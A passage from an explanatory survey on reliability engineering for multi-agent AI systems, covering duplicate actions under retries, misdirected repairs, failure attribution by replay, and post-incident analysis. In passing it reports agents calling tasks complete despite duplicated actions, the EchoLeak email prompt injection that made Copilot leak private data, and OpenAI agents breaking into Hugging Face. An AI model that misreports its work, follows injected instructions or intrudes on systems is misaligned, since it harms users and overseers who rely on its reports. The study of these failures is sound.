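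A slow operation can trigger the same warning. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that Gemini CLI warned of a potential loop while a single text search was working through a large folder. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user's agent was playing a browser game by pressing arrow keys and taking a screenshot after each move. The detector treated the screenshots as a loop. The reply said that the behaviour was valid but that users could not turn the detector off.

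### Effects that earlier attempts leave behind

When an orchestrator retries a task, the new attempt may start with records left by earlier ones. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, 21 events accumulated across six invocations of one task. The component being tested was correct and even idempotent, but the leftover events made it fail. No change to the code could have fixed that, so every further repair round was wasted.

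The platform already protected against repeated actions, but only for recovery steps its developers had listed in advance. The events came from an unlisted action the agent had chosen during the run.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often retries repeat an action. It gave nine models tasks that used simulated billing, email, ticket and deployment services, and injected faults such as lost replies. A ledger recorded every action that took effect over 25,930 runs. When the software around the model automatically retried failed calls, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software did not report the failures to the model, so the model could not check whether the first call had worked.

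The stronger models handled a lost reply well if they could see it. After a timeout, they usually checked whether the action had taken effect, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. They did much worse when the original request was still on its way. In 56% of runs, the check found nothing, the model sent the request again, and both requests took effect.

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem without a known limit on how late a request can arrive. The argument compares two situations:

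1. In the first, the request was lost and will never take effect. An agent that always completes the task within some time T must therefore send it again by then.
2. In the second, the request will take effect after a delay longer than T plus the time a new record takes to show up in a lookup. Until that happens, every lookup gives the same answer as in the first situation.
3. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it sends the request again in both. In the second, the action happens twice.

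An idempotency key, which is a unique key for each action, prevents duplicates as long as every retry carries the same key. Some LangGraph developers added such keys to prevent duplicates after a restart. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Nearly all the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key.

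When delays varied widely, waiting before a retry was a poor substitute for having the supervising software attach keys. With an hour's wait, 84% of runs were correct, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With the keys, 94% were correct, and the average run took a minute and a half.

Supervision could also make a model less careful. One version of Li's software told the model that the software would check before repeating any request, but this check could not detect a request in transit any better than the model could. With this version, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help in 3% of runs with a late request, down from 12%, and its duplication rate rose from 50% to 71%. Across the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so a person reading the report would rarely have noticed the duplication.

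These rates depend on faults that Li introduced deliberately, and real services may lose or delay far fewer requests. Every task also ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. In a separate test without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% after faults that a lookup could resolve.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) judges the decision to retry separately from its result, since a reckless retry may turn out well. By its definition, a retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence shows that the first request did not take effect and no longer can, which a lookup that finds nothing does not establish on its own.

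They also tested whether models keep using the right key when a second, invalid one appears in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes with either wording. The experiment covered only four invented software tasks, and the researchers wrote the misleading label themselves. Still, the result supports Li's suggestion that the harness should attach one key to each intended action and stop the model from replacing it.

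### Repairs sent to the wrong components

After a failed test, an orchestrator has to decide which agents should fix the fault. Shaikh and colleagues' platform assigned repairs to the agent for every component that the failed test scenario covered. In one incident, the scenario covered five components but the fault involved only two. The platform asked all five agents for repairs, and the three whose components had no fault broke working code.

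An agent's participation in a failed scenario is weak evidence that it caused the failure. In the refund service, every refund involves the intake, policy and payment agents. If the intake agent leaves out a customer's request for store credit and the customer receives a card refund, assigning blame by coverage would implicate all three agents because they all took part. The policy agent might then change a rule that was correct.

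Misdirected repair was also expensive. One repair period took 943 agent turns, of which 451 went on reading files or searching.

The platform now keeps a map of how its components depend on each other and records five checkpoints as an operation passes between them. The first missing checkpoint shows where the operation stopped. When the evidence is ambiguous, the platform is supposed to fall back to a broader repair instead of excluding a component that may be at fault. In one case, the platform woke two components instead of five. The situation that prompted the new design has not yet come up in live use, so the team has not seen whether the platform would handle it correctly.

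### Checks that block correct work

In twelve incidents, the platform's checks rejected work that was later confirmed correct. All twelve ended with a failed component or no repair attempts left. The faulty stall detector and the coverage rule account for two of them. The table lists six of the others.

| What the check did | Why this was wrong | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited a repair agent to the files named in a diagnosis | The diagnosis had missed the file with the defect | 107 turns, no accepted write, component lost |
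| Rejected code that looked like an empty shell | The code followed a pattern in the framework's own documentation | 16 rejected writes across four services |
| Compared an agent's quotation only with the file the agent had named | The quoted lines were real but came from another file the agent had seen | Three valid quotations refused |
| Tried to log in to the finished product with one type of credential | The product's services used another type | Six repair loops, about an hour |
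| Required a record that this mode of operation never produced | The product had passed every test and the verifier had approved it | A successful run marked as failed |
| Treated an unexpected empty file as an unauthorised change by the agent | The test software had created the file | The same error every time until the component failed |

In the worst case, the platform had restricted reading as well as writing. The agent could not open the file that contained the defect, so it could not discover that the diagnosis was wrong. It used 107 turns without an accepted write. The platform now grants access to a file after refusing an agent's request for it twice, because an agent that keeps naming a file in its own component may be right. In one later run, this rule granted access five times, including to the file whose restriction had caused a component to fail the day before.

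Each of these checks exists to stop bad work, and the platform has more of them than most. Shaikh and colleagues accept that a more permissive orchestrator would block correct work less often but offer weaker guarantees. Some components were too large for the normal process, so the team built them without most of the test stages, which allowed a limited comparison of the two approaches. Those runs were the first to produce a product that people could open in a browser, but they also exposed defects that the missing stages had been handling unnoticed. The team chose the lighter process because of the kind of product, so differences between the products may explain the difference in results.

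### Two principles

Shaikh and colleagues trace these failures to two requirements that the platform did not meet. The first is that different things need different identifiers. A failing check had the same name whether or not the repair was working. A map of the system gave two separate databases the same name and so showed a connection that did not exist.

An identifier can also be too specific. The platform labelled each saved change with a code that included the transaction number, so two identical changes received different codes and the platform could not recognise the second as a repeat.

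The second requirement concerns evidence. An orchestrator should act on a measurement only if the measurement meets three conditions:

- It is able to change. The stall detector's fingerprint could not.
- It belongs to the thing the orchestrator is judging. A test that fails because of records from earlier attempts says nothing about the current code.
- It gives the same result under identical conditions.

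The last condition matters because agents write many of the platform's tests, and an agent's test may pass or fail at random. The platform labels every test result with codes for the exact files, the software environment and the test definition. If two results with the same labels disagree, it sets both aside instead of rerunning the test until it passes.

The rule about identifiers emerged separately in two parts of the platform, which Shaikh and colleagues consider their best evidence that it applies beyond their own system. This is modest support, since one team built both parts. The false alarms in Gemini CLI, a separate system, are better evidence because its detector also failed to distinguish calls that differed only in their arguments.

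### The seven proposed mechanisms

Shaikh and colleagues use these findings to derive seven mechanisms, which they call reliability primitives. Each applies to a whole task given to an agent, whereas a web service would apply its controls to a single request.

| Mechanism | How it works | State and reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Progress-based stopping | Stops an agent when evidence that can change shows no progress | Running; stops over repeated evidence became rare |
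| Effect contract | Compares what a task declared it would change with what it changed | Running; two services met a newly declared data format at the first attempt |
| Effect ledger | Records completed actions so that a retry does not repeat them | Not built |
| Layered budgets | Sets separate limits for each run, component, failure, repair strategy and session, and tries a stronger model before giving up | Running; the stronger model is available in 4 of 11 repair strategies |
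| Failure routing | Uses the dependency map and checkpoints to choose which component to repair | Running; components woken fell from five to two in one case |
| Testing the checks | Runs 13 checks on work known to be correct, and refuses to start the platform if any of them rejects it | Running; the related rule on refused files admitted five in one run |
| Quarantine of unstable results | Sets aside test results that disagree under identical conditions | Running; no measured result |

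The study documents the 21 leftover events but does not show that the ledger it proposes would address them. The results for the other mechanisms come from before-and-after comparisons on a platform that was changing in other ways at the same time, and Shaikh and colleagues say that none of these results should be read as the size of an effect.

They have designed a controlled experiment to fill this gap. It would run the same work with the same injected faults on two versions of the platform, one with ordinary retries, timeouts and circuit breakers and the other with the seven mechanisms. The main measures would be how often an action happens twice and how much work each fault destroys. If neither problem mattered under realistic faults, the team would abandon the project.

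The platform can't yet supply all the data for this. It doesn't record the cost of each task, and it reports the same outcome when it stops a stalled agent, runs out of budget or correctly prevents a duplicate. Until it reports these three cases separately, the team can't count how many of the platform's stops were mistakes.

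## How investigators find the step that caused a failure

Shaikh and colleagues' platform sent repairs to the wrong agents because it chose them based on where a test failed rather than where the fault began. A person reading a trace can make the same mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the symptom of a failure, such as an error message or a failing test, from its cause, which may be a file that the agent misread many steps earlier. Restarting the agent from the symptom is too late because the wrong idea is still in its context.

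### The decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failed run as the decisive step, the earliest mistaken action whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. The definition assumes that everything before that action stays the same and that later steps adjust to the correction.

Suppose the intake agent in the refund service leaves the request for store credit out of its note. The run succeeds only if the customer receives $40 in credit. The percentages are invented.

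| Step | What happens | Correction that would rescue the run | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The customer's message arrives | | 90% |
| 1 | The intake agent looks up the order | None needed | 90% |
| 2 | The intake agent writes a note without the request for credit or the closed card | Include both | 30% |
| 3 | The policy agent approves a $40 refund | None needed; the decision is right | 30% |
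| 4 | The payment agent refunds the card, and the bank rejects the payment because the card is closed | Choose credit, though nothing in the context suggests it | 30% |
| 5 | The payment agent tries the card again | Choose credit | 10% |
| 6 | The payment agent tells the customer that the refund failed | Issue credit instead of giving up | 0% |

The first visible error is at step 4, and the customer learns of the failure at step 6. The decisive step is step 2.

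The last column follows Shen and colleagues' prefix value, the probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from that point. If V(t) is the value after step t, the loss at that step is V(t−1) − V(t). The losses are 60 points at step 2, 20 at step 5 and 10 at step 6. They add up to the run's initial 90% chance of success, so step 2 accounts for two thirds of the failure. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss decisive, though it may not be the earliest correctable mistake.

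*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a third rule, under which the cause is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake does not count if a later agent has the job of catching it. If the policy agent's instructions had told it to compare the note with the customer's message, the cause under this rule would be step 3. Investigators who use different rules can therefore read the same trace correctly and name different steps.

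### What the trace has to contain

The policy agent's output, "Approved: refund $40", would be the same whether it had ignored the request for credit or never received it. Investigators can tell which happened only from the agent's input. Chen and colleagues tested how much having the agents' inputs matters on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A model that read the complete traces identified the step that caused the failure in 28% of cases. This fell to 18% without the agents' inputs, and to 16% when the description of the system was also removed.

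A trace that supports an investigation contains:

- the exact text each model received at each step, including anything the harness added;
- each model output, and each tool call with its arguments, raw result and status;
- the versions and settings of the model, prompts, tools and harness;
- each handoff message, as the sender wrote it and as the receiver got it;
- an identifier that links every child run to the step in the parent run that started it.

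Because version numbers were missing, Al Hasan and Biswas could not explain why reports of forgetful agents declined. Investigators need links between a parent agent's trace and its subagents' traces, because the parent may receive only a subagent's final message, and its trace would then contain none of the work behind that message.

When the harness truncates a tool result, a log of the text delivered to the model contains only the shortened version. The harness therefore also has to save the raw result, or at least its original length and a hash of its contents.

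The investigator also needs to rule out faults in the agent's environment, which can look like bad behaviour by the agent. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes a check for failed logins, missing data and similar faults before anyone interprets an answer.

### From the timeline to a replay

The investigator first merges all the agents' traces into one timeline, then works backwards from the symptom, asking at each step where the information came from. In the refund service, the rejected payment leads back to the policy decision, then to the case note, then to the customer's message. The request for credit is in the message but missing from the note, so the investigator suspects step 2.

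Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) automate this search in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. A model traces the information backwards, then follows the same steps forwards, marking where an error entered, changed or disappeared. It looks separately for loops, in which agents repeat themselves without passing on a new error.

Reading the record of a run can suggest which step caused the failure but can't confirm it. To test a suspected step, the investigator restores the system to its state just before that step, corrects the step and lets the same agents continue. Shen and colleagues did this for a coding agent by starting a fresh container, running the recorded commands in order, and comparing every output and changed file with the record. They discarded a run at the first mismatch. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs (74%); the others printed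 values that changed each time, so their output didn't match the record.

A replay of the refund service must use a test copy of the payment tool, or it will pay real customers again. Recorded tool results can replace a live service only until the corrected agent makes a call that the original agent never made. The agents' history must also match the state of the systems outside them. If the investigator corrects the note but restores a database in which a refund has already gone to the wrong account, the agents face a situation that could not have occurred with the correct note. The investigator can avoid this by restarting from a point before the mistake.

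Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators should not blame a failure on something in an agent's history without changing the history and rerunning the agent. They list four useful changes: repairing an error, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error that was not there. In one experiment they cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words were attributed to a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own reasoning.

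The same method can test a new release. The investigator replays the failed case with the old version of one component and everything else unchanged. If an update changed the model, the intake prompt and the order tool together, that takes three tests. Testing one component at a time can miss a fault that needs two changes at once, and testing every combination of old and new versions of the three components takes eight tests. When Anthropic made three overlapping changes to Claude Code, users' complaints alone were not enough to separate the causes.

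Comparing the failed run with a successful run of the same task, on the same versions, helps investigators choose what to test. The wording will differ throughout, so they should look for the first difference in information. For example, if the intake note mentions store credit in the successful run but not in the failed one, they can replay the failed run with the successful run's note. A flaw that appears in both runs was not enough to cause the failure by itself.

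An explanation that holds for one case may not hold for others. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a further test in which the same agent attempts different tasks where it could make the same error. For instance, an agent that forgot to save its analysis of a spreadsheet is asked to query a database and save the result. If the error never recurs, the explanation applies only to the original task. A model decides whether the error has recurred, so its mistakes can make the test results wrong.

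### How many repeats a conclusion needs

A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single successful replay proves little. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific programming, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure within the first three attempts.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often a replay succeeds by luck, using 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. When the researchers went back to a random step and repeated the agent's own action without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If an investigator corrects a step and a single replay then succeeds, that success could easily be luck too.

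They use the original action as a placebo, replaying it five times and the corrected action five times from the same step, and count only the difference in successes. If a correction had no effect, five successes against one would occur about 2% of the time, and four against one about 10% of the time. Five repeats are therefore enough to detect only a correction that nearly always works.

Shen and colleagues needed more continuations because they wanted to find the point where a run was lost. They ran 8 continuations from each of a series of points, then raised the number to 32 on each side of the largest apparent drop in success rate. They averaged 331 continuations per failed run. At a 95% confidence limit, zero successes in 8 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and zero in 24 with a rate as high as 12%. When success rates are near 50%, 32 repeats on each side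 can distinguish a difference of about 25 percentage points from chance. Detecting a difference of 10 points requires about 190 on each side.

Randomness can also enter through the restored system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each one using a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. An investigator who had only compared the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. The final scores would not have revealed the problem either, because they were the same in every condition.

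Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a provider's servers. The investigator then has to compare success rates over many runs and include an unedited replay as a control.

### How well automated attribution works

Replay uses a lot of resources, so researchers have tried using models to find the decisive step by reading the trace. They score this failure attribution by agent accuracy, the share of cases in which the model names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it names the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times and a model can name the right agent but the wrong action.

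The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, one built by hand and the rest assembled by an algorithm. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step that caused each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o matched the agent labels most often when it read the whole log at once, and the step labels most often when it read one step at a time.

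| Method | Failed runs | Correct answer to the task supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Who&When, average of both kinds | No | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log | Same | In half the tests | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | Same | In half the tests | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, error tracing | Who&When, 58 from the hand-built system | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
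| Liao and colleagues, error tracing | Who&When, 126 from generated systems | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 from three systems | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and replay | Same | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods was barely above chance at naming the step. Other methods from 2025 did much better. According to Liao and colleagues, GraphTracer, which uses a model trained for the task, named the right step in 28% of runs from the hand-built system and 44% of runs from the generated systems. Their own method, published in October 2026, reached 33% on the hand-built system and 50% on the generated systems. The 50% is for runs of at most ten steps, where a random choice is right 19% of the time. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o for these results. With three newer models, their method's accuracy on the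 hand-built system fell to between 25% and 29%. The method may suit GPT-4o or the benchmark's labelling rules, and so may work less well on an unfamiliar system.

The step that caused a failure is hardest to find when the run is long or the mistake came early. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, step accuracy fell almost to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Chen and colleagues studied several systems, and for one of them, Magentic-One, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first. An omission from an early handoff would usually fall in the first third.

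Models are more useful for rough guidance. On the hand-built system, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of cases when given the whole log. All three original methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a team can use them to decide where to look first even if many individual answers are wrong.

### Agents that investigate their own run

In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents from a failed run investigate it themselves. Each agent rereads its own part of the log and writes a review of its own and the other agents' behaviour. It then votes privately on which component was at fault, and the program counts the votes. In the version the researchers recommend, the agents never see each other's reviews.

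On 121 Who&When runs, this version named the right agent 48% to 55% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 41% for a single model reading the whole log. Most of these systems had three agents, so picking one at random would be right about 36% of the time. The gains were larger in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents and planted faults, where accuracy was 67% to 85%, compared with 33% to 54% for the single model. The method does not name a step, and it used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single model in the two environments where the researchers measured total token use. It also took the number of faulty components from the answer key, which a real investigator does not have.

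When the trading agents read each other's reviews before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models, in one case from 85% to 36%. Most of the reviews mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading data, which included financial results dated later than the simulated day. Agents that had voted for the real culprit kept that vote but also voted for the analyst that handled the odd data. The analyst then received at least as many votes as the culprit. Having the agents question one another recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

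### Labels and repairs

These accuracy figures all measure agreement with a label, which may be wrong. Shen and colleagues compared the answers of four OpenAI models with success rates they had measured by replay. In 47 failed coding runs, only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps the researchers tested, or at 5 of 10 steps a human annotator had marked. Part of the mismatch arises because the models had to find the first mistake, and an agent often recovers from its first mistake. But restarting the agent at a model's chosen step did not improve its results, while restarting at the point indicated by the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%.

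Canale and Soulis test whether a diagnosis works instead of comparing it with a label. Each of 13 recent models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action. Compared with the placebo, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, and the weakest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. In 5 of the 62 failed runs, no model found a repair.

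In one failed run, changing a single step greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its final email was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five when it repeated its original action.

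A repair can succeed without fixing the root cause. In the refund example, choosing credit at step 5 would resolve this customer's case but leave the intake agent's omission uncorrected for the next customer. The score therefore measures the ability to repair a run, which only partly overlaps with the ability to explain why it failed.

### Language models as incident investigators

Companies also use models to investigate failures in ordinary cloud software, and the models' weaknesses there apply to reading agent traces too. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 48,000 simulated investigations. They simplified the task so that mistakes would come from the models' reasoning rather than messy data, and sorted the mistakes into 16 types. Two of the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis were settling on one hypothesis without exploring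 others and keeping a claim after new evidence had contradicted it. An agent that had formed an early theory, or taken one from a hint in its prompt, rarely abandoned it.

Newer models also stall. In 14 of the 806 diagnoses that Canale and Soulis requested, the model spent its whole 64,000-token budget on reasoning and never gave an answer. Seven of the 14 came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Another weakness is mistaking correlation for cause. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says Claude is extremely good at reading logs and traces during an incident but still poor at telling which of several simultaneous changes caused it. He concludes that such tools cannot yet replace human judgment. This is one engineer's experience, but the odd trading data misled the agents in POIROT in much the same way.

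Investigators still use models to read the records because there are too many for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

Controlling what each investigating agent reads can help limit early bias. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) built a system for investigating software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, described in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*. In early trials, a single agent had settled on whatever cause the person reporting the problem suggested. The new system removes that suggestion from the description of the symptoms and gives the suggestion to one agent, which has to look for evidence for and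 against it. Other agents work separately with different methods, and a hypothesis ranks higher if several of them reach it.

The system found the faulty file in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent, a difference that could be chance. Its median cost was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. In one incident, the single agent followed a misleading suggestion. In another, the only fully correct explanation came from the agent that had received the reporter's theory, so discarding such theories altogether would have been a mistake.

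Finding the file was easier than explaining the failure. When two human experts compared the system's top three explanations with the known fix, one accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four.

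## How to write and test a post-incident analysis

A successful replay identifies a step that, if corrected, would have made that one run succeed. A postmortem also has to explain why the system let the mistake cause harm, why nobody stopped it sooner, and what the operator will change. Much of the evidence needed for a postmortem disappears unless the operator decided before the incident to keep it.

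### What the report should contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate human error. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
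- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behaviour. The agent overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one incorrectly.

Calling an error cognitive does not imply that the model has a human-like mind. Cognitive errors come immediately before the harm, but system and contextual factors lead to them. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but when a rate limit blocks the lookup, it gives generic advice instead. The rate limit is the contextual factor that led to the poor advice. When a cause fits two categories, the researchers suggest choosing whichever one helps to identify a repair.

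Each kind of factor needs different evidence. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the incident report from the more sensitive material that the developer should keep for investigators.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers | Prompts and outside information point to contextual factors, and harness logs to system factors. The model's reasoning and actions can reveal all three kinds. |
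| System records | Exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to public documentation | Design and training documents, and a log of changes for each version | System factors |
| Tool records | Each tool's name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Calls attempted, data returned, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after | Contextual factors |

EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an investigator can conclude without logs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories do not include the logs. Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user or had classified it as malicious and followed it anyway. The model's written reasoning might settle the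 question, although it does not always match the process that produced the action.

Teams also need to keep logs for longer than a failure can go unnoticed. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and had agreements with some customers to store nothing. The longest failure in Wu's study went unnoticed for 60 days, by which time a 30-day log would no longer have shown how it began. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. Longer storage costs more and exposes more private data.

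### How long the failure lasted and who noticed it

Wu would add two fields to Ezell and colleagues' list: how long the incident went unnoticed (13 hours to 60 days in Wu's study) and who noticed it (a person reading the output, about 70% of the time). Wu estimates that detecting a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, so a postmortem that gives only the repair time leaves out most of the time the system was failing.

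A failure that goes unnoticed for a long time can also indicate where checks are missing. Faults in ordinary code usually appeared at the next test or run. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places no test covered, such as operating-system permissions, job schedules, and the programs that monitor other programs.

Recording who noticed a fault shows the operator which form of detection worked. In Wu's system, faults were often detected because a user remarked that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and still finds more this way than the automated checks do. A language model that reviews the previous day's output has also found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had bugs of its own, one of which made it report a truncation that had not happened. Anthropic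 credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making it possible to find the Claude Code faults.

Wu's figures may omit the failures that go unnoticed longest, because nobody has found them yet. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive operator.

### What EU rules require

The European Union has two sets of rules on serious AI incidents, but only the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls for a root cause analysis, in the part that applies to models with "systemic risk". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that signs the code must report the chain of events, the harm and how it responded. The root cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

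The company's first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the company can submit the root cause analysis later. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a complete report is due within 60 days after that. The company must keep its records for at least five years. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the law.

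The AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The article does not use the term "root cause analysis" or prescribe a method.

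Under Article 73, however, a provider must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers often respond to an agent failure by editing a prompt and trying again, so they should save the original version and experiment on a copy.

The reporting duty may have little practical effect for now. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk systems were postponed by amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* (European Commission, 2025) presented a draft report form for providers as part of a consultation.

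Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required a report on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, but that it may not cover future incidents. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside both sets of rules, so its operator can decide what goes in the postmortem.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's postmortems divide the causes of each incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it.

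In the invented platform crisis incident, the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the logging function that mixed error messages with results, and the concealer was the finished digest, which looked like any other digest.

More than one failure can hide the same incident. The gateway that delivers messages in Wu's system was once down for nine hours, and three separate safeguards failed to reveal it. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. A program that checked the gateway logged a warning but alerted nobody. A restart script reported success without testing whether the gateway worked. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway by a route that does not depend on it.

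A repair that removes only the trigger leaves the system vulnerable to others. Wu could have deleted the malformed character, but web text will always contain more of them, and a network error could have put the same kind of message into the cache. Operators can't remove every possible trigger, but the amplifiers and concealers are part of their system. The most effective repair in that incident addressed the amplifier by sending log messages to a separate channel.

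Wu reports that every recurrence in the study followed a repair that addressed only the trigger. This fits the argument, but Wu assigned the layers after the events, and knowing that a repair had failed may have made it easier to classify it as superficial.

Wu's procedure for finding the layers requires a diagram of the whole causal chain before anyone changes the code. It also requires asking why the failure happened now and not earlier. The answer is usually that several individually harmless conditions had just occurred together for the first time. Wu introduced the diagram requirement partly because the AI assistant that helps run the system tends to match a symptom to a plausible repair very quickly. One problem went through five successive repairs, though copying a single file would have solved it.

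### The objection to a single root cause

Some safety researchers, notably the physician Richard Cook and the software engineer John Allspaw, object to the idea of a root cause. They argue that a complex system always contains many flaws and has enough defences to survive most of them. An accident happens when several conditions combine, each necessary but not sufficient alone, so choosing one as the root cause mainly shows where the investigator stopped looking.

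Agent incidents provide some support for this. After a week with five incidents, Wu looked for an overly complex component but found that each part was simple and correct by itself. The failures came from combinations that nobody had tested. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had looked beneficial individually but might have caused the problem together. Anthropic found that its instruction to keep Claude Code's messages short had reduced coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

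Automated repair could make the causes even harder to separate. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond to outages and the agents to handle many of them well. He worries about faults that the agents cannot fix and make worse by trying. Human responders would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since. This is a forecast, but it gives investigators a reason to include each automated repair attempt in the timeline, with the evidence the agent had at that moment.

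The argument for naming root causes is that operators have limited time, and a list of thirty contributing conditions may lead to no repair. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since Google's definition of a root cause allows for several in one incident, and the EU code calls for contributing factors in the plural. A postmortem can satisfy both sides by listing the conditions that somebody can change and giving evidence that each one mattered.

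By that standard, "model error" is rarely a sufficient conclusion. Every model makes some mistakes, so the report still has to explain why this mistake reached a customer. The conclusion is more useful when switching models would solve the problem. In the contract-review builds described earlier, for example, weaker models dropped the name of an input field that Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 always passed along. Even then, the operator has to decide how the system should handle the same mistake from the better model.

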